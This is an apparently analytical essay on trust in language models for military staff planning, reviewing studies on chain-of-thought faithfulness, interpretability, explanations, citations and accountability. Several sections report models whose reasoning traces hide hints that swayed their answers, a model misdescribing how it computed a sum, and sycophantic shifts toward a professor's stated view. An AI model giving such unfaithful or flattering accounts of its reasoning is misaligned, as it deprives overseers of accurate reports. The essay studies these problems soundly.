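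People may not use information even when it is on the screen. In a flight simulation that Konaev and colleagues cite, all 25 pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire shut down the engine, even though the other engine readings were normal.

Trust can also collapse after a single surprising error. Konaev and colleagues call this overcorrection, in which people come to rate a system as less reliable than it is. Some of this loss of trust may be reasonable when people can't see what caused the error. For example, an officer might think there is an 80 per cent chance that a model is good, with a 5 per cent error rate, and a 20 per cent chance that it is poor, with a 40 per cent error rate. The officer should then expect 12 per cent of its answers to be wrong. If the first answer is wrong, the chance that the model is good falls to one in three, and the expected error rate rises to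 about 28 per cent.

The officer applies that higher figure to every task, having no reason to limit it to some. If the staff knew that the error came from an out-of-date bridge survey, they could distrust the plans that used the survey and keep using the rest. Five correct answers in a row would bring the officer's estimate back to roughly where it began, but a staff that has stopped using the model will never see them.

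Balis and O'Neill divide trust in military AI into trust in its purpose, data, process, output and surrounding organisation. They treat the five as factors to multiply, so if one is zero, overall trust is zero. Nobody has shown that trust follows this arithmetic, but it does fit the case of a staff facing an unexplained failure. They don't know whether the data or the process is at fault, so they doubt both.

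Finally, opacity makes mistakes harder to fix. Karvonen and colleagues found the cause of Gemma's mistake by editing the program and asking again. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. Someone who saw only the wrong answer might have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic and stopped using it for sums. A staff that can't find the cause of a bad plan has similarly crude options, such as banning the tool or telling everyone to be careful without knowing which plans to check.

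### Why asking the model is not enough

Balis and O'Neill warn that asking a model for its reasons, the obvious remedy for opacity, yields only "a story about a decision", which may be untrue even when it is compelling. Perry concedes that models asked to reason aloud sometimes produce text that does not reflect their internal processes.

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Researchers can't read that process directly, so they test faithfulness by introducing a known cause. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its answer, acknowledges the hint.

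Anthropic published the best-known version of this test in 2025 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. As Young recounts, it used six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length was not a sign of faithfulness. In a further experiment, training made the models use the hints more, but they mentioned using them in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

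Young repeated the test with 498 questions, most from a broad academic exam and the rest from a graduate-level science test. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those. This rate depended heavily on the type of hint.

| Hint | What the model received | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
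| Consistency | A claim that it had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | The supposed opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag that appeared to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The answer that an automated grader expected | 77.7% |
| Unethical | An answer taken from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion is probably the closest match to what happens on a military staff. If an officer mentions in the prompt that the general likes the northern ford, the model may produce a plan for the northern ford. In Young's test, when the professor's view had changed the answer, almost half of the traces did not acknowledge it. Without that acknowledgment, the officer might present the plan to the general as independent support for the general's own idea.

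The models' faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Openness did not guarantee faithfulness either, since Ai2's two fully published models scored 81.0 and 56.9 per cent.

The difference between Anthropic's figures and Young's does not show a year of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledging them was broader. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's, while *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) put it at 59 per cent. Even on the same 10,276 cases, Young's second scoring method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. The figures are more useful for comparing models within one test. Chua and Evans, for example, found that DeepSeek's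 ordinary model described the influence of a cue only 7 per cent of the time, far less often than R1.

*CRoS* (2026) tightens the method by counting only questions that the model first answered correctly, so that a wrong answer is easier to attribute to the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, which make the model less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary test questions. A military equivalent would be to ask whether the northern ford is shallower than the southern one, and then whether the southern ford is shallower than the northern one. If the model answers yes both times and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument was not the real reason for its answer.

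Users may also see less than the researchers did, because products often show only a summary of the reasoning trace or just the final answer. Young searched the traces and final answers for words that would reveal the hint, such as "professor", and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and the prompt asked only for a choice between four options. Either way, someone who read only the answer would usually have missed the hint.

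A trace can mention everything relevant and still not show what mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a model's working. They stopped the model just before a step, let it finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The difference between the two proportions is the step's advantage:

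advantage = chance of the answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, two steps in a model's working looked almost identical, as both raised the possibility of an earlier mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The better ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the data allowed. A model trained specially for the task did fairly well on working that led to a wrong answer and poorly on working that led to a right one. An officer reading such working doesn't know in advance whether the answer is right. The study used small models and mathematics problems, so the size of the gap may differ for military plans.

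Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that a model has inside knowledge of its own workings that better questions could draw out. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and this training improved their predictions. But when they trained each model on the same data about the other, it predicted the other's behaviour just as well as the other did. They note that earlier studies disagree on whether models have such knowledge.

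Stated reasons are still useful as arguments. If the model writes that the northern ford is better because the southern bank is too steep for trucks, the officer can check the slope on a map and judge the reason on its merits, regardless of whether it influenced the output. But the officer can't infer that nothing else influenced the recommendation, or that the model would change it if the bank were less steep.

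### What interpretability research can show

Interpretability researchers try to examine a model's computation directly instead of relying on what the model writes about it. Perry refers several times to the "microscope" that Anthropic's researchers built to do this. In work published in 2025, they broke the activity inside a Claude model into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features activated others as the model produced an answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for another state, the answer changed to that state's capital.

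The same work includes an example of an unfaithful explanation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Researchers are also reconsidering which parts of a network to study. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that single neurons, the basic units that each perform a simple piece of arithmetic, are not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual concern was that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so researchers trained extra networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate these concepts into "features". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's behaviour in about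 as few parts as these features can, so the extra networks may be unnecessary. In a test of whether verbs agreed with their subjects, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues also studied the kind of question about Dallas that Anthropic's researchers had used. They found small sets of neurons that handled single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and adjusting those neurons changed the model's output. Studying models this way should take less computation, because researchers don't have to train additional networks first. But someone could know what a model's parts do and still not know why it recommended a particular plan.

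Karvonen and colleagues tested whether current tools for reading a model's internal activity help predict how a change to the prompt affects its behaviour. They gave an AI agent a record of the model's behaviour and a proposed prompt change, and asked it to estimate whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three such tools, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. One tool's outputs explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change had altered the behaviour.

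The result does not cover methods that alter a model's internal activity, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas. Karvonen and colleagues excluded these because they come close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. An army might therefore use them to check a model for tampering before deploying it, although a careful saboteur might leave fewer traces than the researchers did.

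None of this would help the officer during the two days at the river. The tools need access to the model's internals, which a staff using a supplier's server doesn't have. Someone also has to interpret the results, and a list of active neurons doesn't give the officer a reason to prefer one ford. Perry himself says that no existing model can reliably explain how it reached a decision.

More simply, the officer could change the prompt and run it again. This is how Karvonen and colleagues traced Gemma's error to the names "max" and "min". Each of their investigations involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost one or two dollars. The officer could remove the general's preference from the prompt, or swap the names of the fords, and see whether the recommendation changed. Because answers vary at random, the officer would need several runs to be confident. The method also only tests causes that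 somebody thinks of, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals or rely on the model's own account.

### Perry's case against transparency

Transparency is one of Perry's conditions for trust, but he also argues that people can ask for too much of it. His first argument is that humans are opaque too. A company commander may credit a manoeuvre to terrain and doctrine when it really came from intuition, fatigue and fear. Nobody expects officers to explain their orders by describing the activity of their neurons. Perry thinks commanders should instead ask whether a system behaves consistently, ethically and within acceptable margins of error.

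He is right that officers trust each other mainly on grounds other than explanations, but a language model lacks most of those grounds. A major knows what a captain learned in training because they had much the same training. After months together, the major also knows that this captain is careful with fuel and too optimistic about roads. The captain could also lose a command for recklessness. These things let the major predict where the captain's judgement will fail, without access to the captain's mind. A model's errors can have causes that no colleague would think of, such as the names of two variables. If several headquarters use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

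According to Balis and O'Neill, French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack their parachutes, and regained it after the machine's supervisor had to jump with a parachute chosen at random from those it had packed. Nobody needed to explain the machine, which supports Perry. In place of an explanation, the soldiers had a random check on its work and a person they could identify who would suffer if it failed. Balis and O'Neill say that users of the relatively simple decision-support systems in British defence often know the developers and extend their trust in those people to the software. They expect this to fade as AI spreads. The engineers who trained the officer's model will not share the brigade's risk if it fails.

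A model can be easier to test than a person, even though it is less familiar. A tester can give it the same problem 30 times with one fact changed, and it won't remember the earlier attempts, whereas a captain would. Testing could make up for some of the missing grounds for trust, but it can't give the model a stake in the outcome.

Perry's second argument is about time. He compares questioning a model in the middle of a fight to making a junior officer recite doctrine under fire. The comparison is convincing for a missile warning, but much less so for most of the uses Perry lists, such as comparing courses of action and drafting orders. An officer with two days to plan has time to rerun a prompt and check the stated reasons against a map.

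Third, Perry argues that transparency matters most after the event. The review of Operation Eagle Claw, the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, examined how planning and coordination had broken down, without anyone demanding to look inside the participants' brains. Perry wants models to record their "digital thought processes" as a fighter jet's black box records flight data. He would also build transparency into training and testing, so he objects mainly to demands for explanations during combat.

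The comparison with a flight recorder is imperfect because a recorder stores measurements of what the aircraft did, while a reasoning trace is text that the model generated. In Young's test, about 30 per cent of the traces did not acknowledge the hint that had changed the answer. Investigators would learn more from a record of the exact prompt, documents, settings and model version, because they could then rerun the case and change one thing at a time. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, they cannot do this, and the trace may be the only account they have.

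## Do explanations, sources and stated doubts help people judge an answer?

The officer at the river will usually see more than the plan itself, such as reasons for it, links to supporting documents, or a warning that the depth of the ford is uncertain. These additions affect readers differently, even though they all look like transparency. In experiments, people tend to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they can open the sources or see arguments for and against an answer. A fluent justification mainly leads them to accept more answers, including wrong ones.

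### A test for disclosures

A disclosure clearly helps only if it leads people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If they accept more of both, it has made them more trusting without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Recall is the share of right answers that people accept, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call the remaining share of accepted answers false trust:

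false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted = 1 − precision

Suppose a model produces 50 good plans and 50 bad ones. An officer who sees only the plans accepts 30 good ones and 20 bad ones, so recall is 60 per cent and false trust, the share of accepted plans that are bad, is 40 per cent. With reasons attached, the officer accepts 45 good plans and 28 bad ones. Recall rises to 90 per cent and false trust falls slightly, to 38 per cent, but the officer accepts 8 more bad plans along with the 15 extra good ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan does less than about twice as much damage as rejecting a good one.

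False trust also depends on how accurate the model is. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a false trust of only 10 per cent, without judging any of them. The measure works for comparing groups that face the same mix of right and wrong answers, but not for comparing one experiment with another.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds that readers should be able to tell what each part of the reasoning does and find the step where an error began. An officer who can do that may be able to repair a plan instead of throwing it away.

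### Reasons for an answer

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates online and asked each to judge an AI's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems themselves. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The study had five groups of about 25 people each. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, the model that had produced the answer. The third saw the answer with a summary of that trace, which is closer to what commercial products show. The fourth read an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards.

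| What people saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
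| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But by their own measure, the answer alone produced the highest false trust. They suggest that participants who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it, which is plausible, since 53.1 per cent is close to what guessing would achieve. The one-sided argument did increase the acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent, but the full trace barely changed it. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, though by smaller margins than those who saw two-sided arguments, so the claim that only two-sided arguments truly improved people's judgement is too strong.

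The statistical tests support less than the percentages suggest. Palod and colleagues made 12 comparisons between the two-sided group and the other four groups, covering correct judgements, wrong answers accepted and right answers accepted. Two differences were significant at the usual threshold. People given two-sided arguments judged more accurately than those given the answer alone, and accepted fewer wrong answers than those given one-sided arguments. Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 tests. Palod and colleagues did not test differences in false trust, and the margins of error for all five conditions overlap. The two-sided format is promising, but a study of this size can't establish that it works.

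Participants who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often about the one-sided argument (83.0 per cent), although a different model had produced the answer, and least often about the reasoning trace (56.5 per cent). When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. Feeling that they understood the model was therefore a poor guide to whether its answer was right. Because traces can leave out what caused an answer, participants who felt they understood the model may not have understood it.

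Two-sided arguments may also make people who know the subject worse at judging answers. When participants said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 80.0 per cent of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5 per cent with arguments for and against. When they said they could not solve the problem, the two-sided arguments raised correct judgements from 46.7 to 56.7 per cent. These subgroups are too small to be conclusive, but an experienced planner might let a weak objection override a sound judgement.

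The quality of the objections probably matters. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI's answer is right, and the case against it lists possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong. An officer would learn more from an objection specific to the plan, such as that the survey of the southern bank predates last month's flood.

### Mistakes in the reasoning

An explanation can help readers spot a bad answer only if they notice that something is wrong with the explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 online workers in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each worker read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a scenario was morally acceptable. Each scenario consisted of an image and a short text. The researchers first checked that the explanations were sound, then planted errors in many of them.

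| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Essential step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers missed most omissions. Some of the 39.4 per cent who did report an error were probably guessing, since 15.5 per cent reported errors in sound explanations. Omissions were also the most common type of error in unaltered explanations from six AI models. An explanation for choosing the northern ford might correctly describe its depth and the road leading to it, but leave out that the enemy can see the ford from a ridge. Nothing in it would be false, so the officer would have to know what belongs in such a plan and notice what was missing. Having a second model check the explanation might not help much, because the AI models that Park and colleagues tested also missed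 omissions far more often than other errors.

Confident wording made readers less critical. Compared with a neutral tone, words such as "definitely" and "obvious" cut the odds of a reader reporting an error by nearly 40 per cent. Trust and agreement barely changed, so a commander would not have detected the effect by surveying staff about their trust in the model. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments had left this question open.

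Park and colleagues stress that people tended to trust the system when they agreed with its verdict, even if its reasoning was flawed (agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82). This is less worrying for moral questions than it would be for fuel estimates, because a reader who thinks a verdict is right has some reason to trust the system that gave it. Readers also paid some attention to the quality of the reasoning, since trust fell by about a point when it contained a contradiction or a made-up claim.

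### Sources people can open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations directly with sources. They gave 308 American adults, recruited online, eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. The researchers had written Theta's responses beforehand with help from commercial chatbots, and varied whether the answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

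| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the share of people who were correct when Theta was right and the share who were correct when it was wrong. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions most people get wrong.

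Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they helped people judge the answers. People's ratings of Theta's justifications help explain the difference. On a seven-point scale, explanations without sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. If a model can justify wrong answers as well as right ones, a good justification is almost no evidence that an answer is right. With sources alone, the ratings were 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones, so people could tell them apart a little.

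Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on the model's accuracy and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the percentages in the table held for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, adding explanations would lead people to accept about 5.9 more right answers and 0.9 more wrong ones per 100 answers. They would be worth adding unless accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For the officer, whose ratio was 50 to 1, sources alone would be better. But Kim and colleagues warn that people may react differently to a more accurate model.

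Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, against 24.2 per cent for those who did not. Most answers from those who clicked were therefore still wrong, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Those who clicked also spent longer on a question, an average of 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and might have done better anyway.

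In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources more often (63.8 per cent against 25.8 per cent). The tasks differed, but having to explain themselves to a researcher may have encouraged people to check the sources.

Contradictions in an explanation also helped people judge answers. Theta wrongly answered yes to a question about Brazil, but then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Across the three wrong explanations that contradicted themselves, 69.7 per cent of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong explanations that were consistent. Software could highlight such contradictions for an officer, but it wouldn't catch a wrong plan that is consistent.

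### Citations as decoration

Sources can also increase trust without supporting the answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to relevant search results, and others got links that the researchers took at random from other people's questions.

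Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The study counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over it to see the web address, which happened for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Because they chose which answers to check, checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked answers they already doubted. Participants who checked a random citation trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citation (7.55 against 7.73).

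In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population, links and citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

These results need not contradict the finding that sources help, because the experiments measured different things. Kim and colleagues used real sources and measured whether people reached the right answer, while the other two experiments measured trust. Even in Kim's experiment, people were more confident in their final answers when sources were present, including when Theta was wrong (5.43 against 4.92 out of 7). A citation seems to reassure people whether or not they open it, but it can correct their mistakes only if it leads to something relevant. Real field reports listed beneath the river-crossing plan could therefore help an officer who reads them and falsely reassure one who doesn't.

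### Stated doubts

A model could also warn readers when its answer is likely to be wrong. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and answers with a higher probability tend to be right more often. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 online participants could judge from the text alone whether an answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now well out of date.

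The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was 75 to 78 per cent for the models' own probabilities, but only 59 to 60 per cent for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. These participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

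Other participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in long, short and very short versions. They were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers may have made models too convincing by training them on people's preferences, which favor detailed explanations.

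The researchers then selected the judgements where the wording matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing data, so nobody used a system that chose its wording this way.

Even then, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they had little knowledge of their own to draw on. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants were right 33 per cent of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. A warning about the enemy forecast would be more useful to an officer who can ask for another reconnaissance flight than to one who can only guess.

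*Human Trust in AI Search* found that highlighting the system's confidence made people less willing to trust and share its conclusions, whether that confidence was high or low. Perhaps any mention of confidence reminded readers that the system could be wrong. Steyvers's participants did distinguish between levels of doubt, possibly because plain phrases are easier to interpret than highlighting. An army would have to test its own format, since a warning that lowers trust in every answer equally does not help the officer decide which ones to check.

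### Everyday conversations

Participants in an experiment know they are supposed to judge the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

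In 31.9 per cent of those exchanges, the chatbot's answer appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority. Only 1.33 per cent contained an explicit web address. That is a ratio of 24 to 1, but the true gap is probably smaller. A reviewer checked a sample of the appeals that the software had detected and found that only about two-thirds were genuine, which would bring the ratio nearer 16 to 1. The saved records may also lack links that users saw. Among answers from the search service Perplexity that appeared to cite something, 39.8 per cent had no source in the record.

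Even so, these users often received answers that referred to evidence but gave them no source to open. A military buyer could avoid this by requiring any plan that mentions a bridge survey to include a link to it.

Users visibly questioned 28.7 per cent of the answers. Biswas and Lin divide these replies into checking, such as asking for a source or "Are you sure?", and challenging, which means disputing the answer or offering a correction. Neither measures trust, because users who trust the chatbot may still need a source for a report, and others may distrust it but leave without replying. The records also don't include visits to other websites, so someone who appears to accept an answer may have looked it up elsewhere.

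A user can also appear to check an answer without verifying it. If they ask "Are you sure?", the reply comes from the same system that made the claim and may repeat the mistake. The user's challenge can also be wrong. If an officer tells the model that a ford is deeper than its answer stated and the model changes the plan, the officer looks careful in the transcript, but the original depth may have been correct.

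When chatbots expressed uncertainty, users questioned their answers slightly more, and that questioning leaned slightly more towards checking than challenging. This tendency was stronger in conversations that began with a request for technical help. Where the records included a reasoning trace, users leaned towards challenging in one collection and checking in the other. The users, chatbots and tasks differed between the collections, so these associations can't show what the traces caused.

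Users also differed in how often they questioned answers. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. A headquarters that reported only its average rate of checking could miss the teams that never check.

### From volunteers to staff officers

The experiments on reasoning traces, planted errors, sources, citations and doubts expressed in words all used paid participants recruited online, not trained professionals doing their own work. As with the puzzle experiments, trained staff may behave differently. Officers know more about what a good plan contains, but they may have less time for each page than a participant had for a trivia question.

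Knowing a subject does not guarantee good judgement of a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence that people who rated their knowledge of a topic higher were better at spotting the model's wrong answers, although self-ratings are a weak measure of training. Biswas and Lin recall the American case of Mata v. Avianca, in which a judge penalised lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented, even though the lawyers had the training to look the decisions up.

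An army could test its own planners by giving them plans with known errors and varying the information that comes with each plan. It would need to count the good plans they reject as well as the bad ones they accept, and collect more data than the studies so far. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 58.0 per cent of wrong answers when given one-sided arguments and 46.9 per cent when given two-sided ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large, the army would need about 320 independent judgements of bad plans in each condition, roughly three times as many as that experiment had.

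## Who answers when a model's advice goes wrong?

Accountability affects trust because people behave differently when they expect to answer for a result. So does Perry's dog, which has learned what happens when its owner catches it taking food off the table. A language model doesn't learn this way from its user. If an officer scolds it, it may apologise, but it won't be more careful with the next officer's plan. Developers do reward and penalise a model's outputs during training, which is the closest equivalent to training a dog, but an officer using the model can't do this.

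An officer who trusts a model because somebody is accountable for it is trusting that the people who built, approved and run it had good reason to do their jobs properly. The officer also depends on them to correct its failures. If the model reports a supply shortage that doesn't exist, somebody has to find the cause and warn every other headquarters that uses the model, and punishing whoever was at fault doesn't accomplish either task.

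How well sanctions work depends on whether investigators can trace a mistake. Suppose a bad plan does 1,000 units of harm to the brigade, and a check that always catches bad plans costs a tired officer 2 units of effort. If 5 per cent of the model's plans are bad, each check saves the brigade 50 units on average. The officer, though, may compare the effort with the likely penalty. Let e be the share of plans that are bad, q the chance that investigators trace a bad plan to the officer, and P the penalty. An officer who thought only about the penalty would check if

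e × q × P > 2

If investigators trace every bad plan, a penalty above 40 is enough. If they trace one in four, it has to exceed 160. If a better model then cuts the share of bad plans to 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 800, even though each check still saves the brigade 10 units. Most officers care about the brigade for its own sake, so the real figures would be lower. But penalties for bad outcomes still become less effective as models improve, and a good record of who did what partly offsets this.

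### From prompt to order

Perry describes three parts of accountability: human authority over the decision, an audit trail, and a chain of command that specifies who gives the model its task, who interprets its output and who decides.

Human authority can take two forms. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens, as with the river-crossing plan. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. For example, a model might redirect fuel trucks automatically and show each change to a duty officer, who can cancel it. If the trucks leave ten minutes after each change and the officer checks the screen once an hour, the officer will be in time to cancel only about one change in six.

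People who use a chatbot decide how to act, but they may leave the judging to it. Perry thinks a chatbot always keeps a person in the loop, because people write the prompts and decide what to do with the answers. Shaw and Nave's participants were in the loop too, and they followed most of the chatbot's wrong advice.

An audit trail is a record of inputs, outputs and human decisions from which investigators can reconstruct an event. For the river crossing, it might look like this:

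| Step | What happens | What to record | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The army allows the model for this kind of planning | Test results, permitted tasks, known weaknesses | The approving official |
| Tasking | An officer writes the prompt | The full prompt, and the documents supplied with their dates | The planning officer |
| Generation | The model returns three plans | Model version, settings, and every output, including repeat runs | The system's administrator |
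| Interpretation | A logistics officer checks the plans | Facts checked, sources opened, changes and objections | The logistics officer |
| Decision | The commander chooses a plan | The options presented, the time available and the reasons | The commander |
| Order | The staff issues the order and the trucks move | The plan behind the order, the fuel used and any faults | The operations officer |

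Suppose fuel goes to the wrong unit because the plan assumed a shortage that did not exist. Investigators would first look for the shortage in the documents the planning officer supplied. If it came from an outdated supply report, the unit that sent the report would have to explain why it was out of date. If no document mentions it, the model made it up. The investigators would then ask whether earlier tests had revealed this weakness and whether the approving official had warned the staff. They would also check whether the logistics officer had compared the plan with current stocks, and whether the commander had allowed enough time to do so.

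Perry's proposed log covers the model's inputs, processing steps and outputs. Investigators could use those records to rerun the prompt, but they couldn't tell from them alone whether an officer had reviewed the plan carefully or approved it without reading it. Software can record most of the items in the table automatically. The notes on what people checked take effort to write, and staff under pressure will be tempted to fill them in afterwards.

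### Who could be responsible?

Perry asks whether responsibility for a model's unexpected output lies with the developers who trained it, the personnel who deployed it or the commander who acted on its advice. The operator, here the planning officer, should be considered too. Each of these parties could have prevented different mistakes.

The commander sets the deadline, chooses the plan and can refuse to use the model, but usually knows little about how the supplier tested it. The planning officer is best placed to notice that a fuel figure looks wrong, but may have had no say in which model the army bought. The agency that deploys the model writes the contract, trains the staff and can compare failures across headquarters, which nobody on site can do. The developer knows the most about how the model was trained and may be the only one able to repair it. But the developer doesn't know the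 commander's intentions, and on a classified network it may never see the prompt.

Lawyers often ask who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. If the model invented a shortage that a glance at the stock list would have exposed, that party is probably the planning staff. If the model's supplier knew that it often invented shortages and did not tell the army, that party is the supplier. An agency that approved the model without testing it on supply problems could also have avoided the harm at low cost, and a single failure can involve all three.

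Perry gives two answers that are hard to reconcile. He writes that language models "cannot and should not absolve human commanders of their responsibility", and he ends his discussion by insisting on the moral responsibility of command. But he also proposes that, until policymakers settle the matter, responsibility should rest with "those who understand the systems best: their creators".

One way to reconcile them is to have the commander answer for the order and the developer for defects in the product. Perry opens his chapter on control with a remark by Admiral Hyman Rickover that fits: "You may delegate it, but it is still with you." By that view, giving the developer a share of responsibility doesn't reduce the commander's. But Perry never draws this distinction, and his reason for holding the developers responsible is weak. They know more about the model than anyone else, but even they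 can't reliably explain why it recommended the northern ford, and they know much less about the river than the staff do. A commander who took Perry's proposal literally would also have less reason to check the plan.

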